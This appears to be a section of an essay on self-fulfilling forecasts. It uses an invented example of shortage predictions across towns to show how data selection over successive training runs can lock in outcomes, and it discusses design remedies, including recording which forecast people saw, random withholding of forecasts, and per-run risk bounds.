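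### Three clean runs

A company forecasts shortages in 100 towns, all of which react like the first town. Before the company publishes any forecasts, shops sell out on 60% of days in 30 of the towns and on 40% of days in the other 70 towns.

In the first run, the model trains on 1,000 records taken evenly from all the towns. It forecasts rates of 60% for the first group and 40% for the second. Once the company publishes these forecasts, the rates move to 80% and 30%.

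An experiment selector then chooses where to collect 9,000 more records. It is designed to give the next model a low log loss, so it takes 90% of the records from the towns where shops sell out on 80% of days, since sellouts are easier to predict there.

The second run trains on all 10,000 records, which don't mention the published forecasts. The company then expands to 900 new towns that react the same way. The company has no records from these towns, so the predictor gives the overall rate, 0.72. After publication, shops in the new towns sell out on 80% of days. The third run learns this from their records and correctly forecasts 0.80.

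| | Selector favours predictable towns | Selector samples all towns evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Second run's forecast for a new town | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Days with sell-outs in new towns afterwards | 80% | 30% |
| Third run's forecast for those towns | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Every run minimizes plain log loss on a fixed dataset, and nobody chooses a model by its results. Yet the selector's objective determines whether 900 towns have shortages on 80% or 30% of days. So even if each run is clean, the series as a whole may not be. More rides would have corrected the bus passengers' models, but more data won't correct this result because the new records confirm the forecast.

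Bengio and colleagues' rule for learned components that choose tools would prevent part of this, because it gives them credit only for bringing predictions closer to the posterior, not for picking easy records. But an employee might choose the same 30 towns because they are close to the office, and the new towns would end up the same.

### What the dataset and the choice of model must satisfy

The company should record which forecast people saw with every outcome. The second run could then learn that high forecasts raise the rate and low ones lower it, and report that in a new town a forecast of either 0.3 or 0.8 would come true if published. The surrounding code would have to choose between them explicitly. The company should also withhold some forecasts at random, because it published high forecasts only in towns that already had more shortages, which makes it harder to separate the forecast's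 effect from the town's.

Rubi and Johannes discuss a stricter proposal, training only on questions where the forecast stayed hidden until the outcome was known. A predictor trained this way would learn the rates that hold without a forecast, 60% and 40%, and gain nothing from influence. But it would be wrong on days when people see its forecast. Hiding one answer also fails if people ask the same question again and see a similar answer, or if another company publishes its own forecast. Two predictors trained this way could each predict the reaction to the other's answer and arrive at a fixed point together. Predictors from successive runs could do the same. Bengio and colleagues leave interactions between several Predictors to future work.

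The company could also set the rule for choosing new records before seeing any results and give every town a known chance of selection, so that a later run can correct for uneven sampling. If the choice depends on how the last deployment went, the later run needs a record of that too.

If a developer trains $k$ predictors and keeps the one that does best after deployment, the chance that it is dangerous is at most $k$ times the chance for a single predictor. In the earlier invented example, the chance for a single predictor was at most 28 in a million, so choosing among 20 could raise the limit to 560 in a million. If the developer does three runs and doesn't choose among the resulting predictors, the chance that at least one is dangerous is at most 84 in a million, provided the same bound holds for each run whatever happened in the earlier ones.

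However, that bound measures danger using each run's own posterior. If the records omit the published forecasts, the posterior may not include their effect on shortages, and the second run could appear safe under the bound.

Starting each run from new random parameters keeps a network's learned behavior from passing directly to the next one, but the data and training settings can still carry over. A developer who keeps a learning rate because the last deployment went well is also selecting by consequences. Applied strictly, the ban on such selection would stop developers from redesigning a Predictor in response to an accident it caused, which few people would accept. Developers could instead turn the accident into a fixed test and choose later models by their accuracy on it. The accident would still influence the next model, but only through a test that others could inspect.
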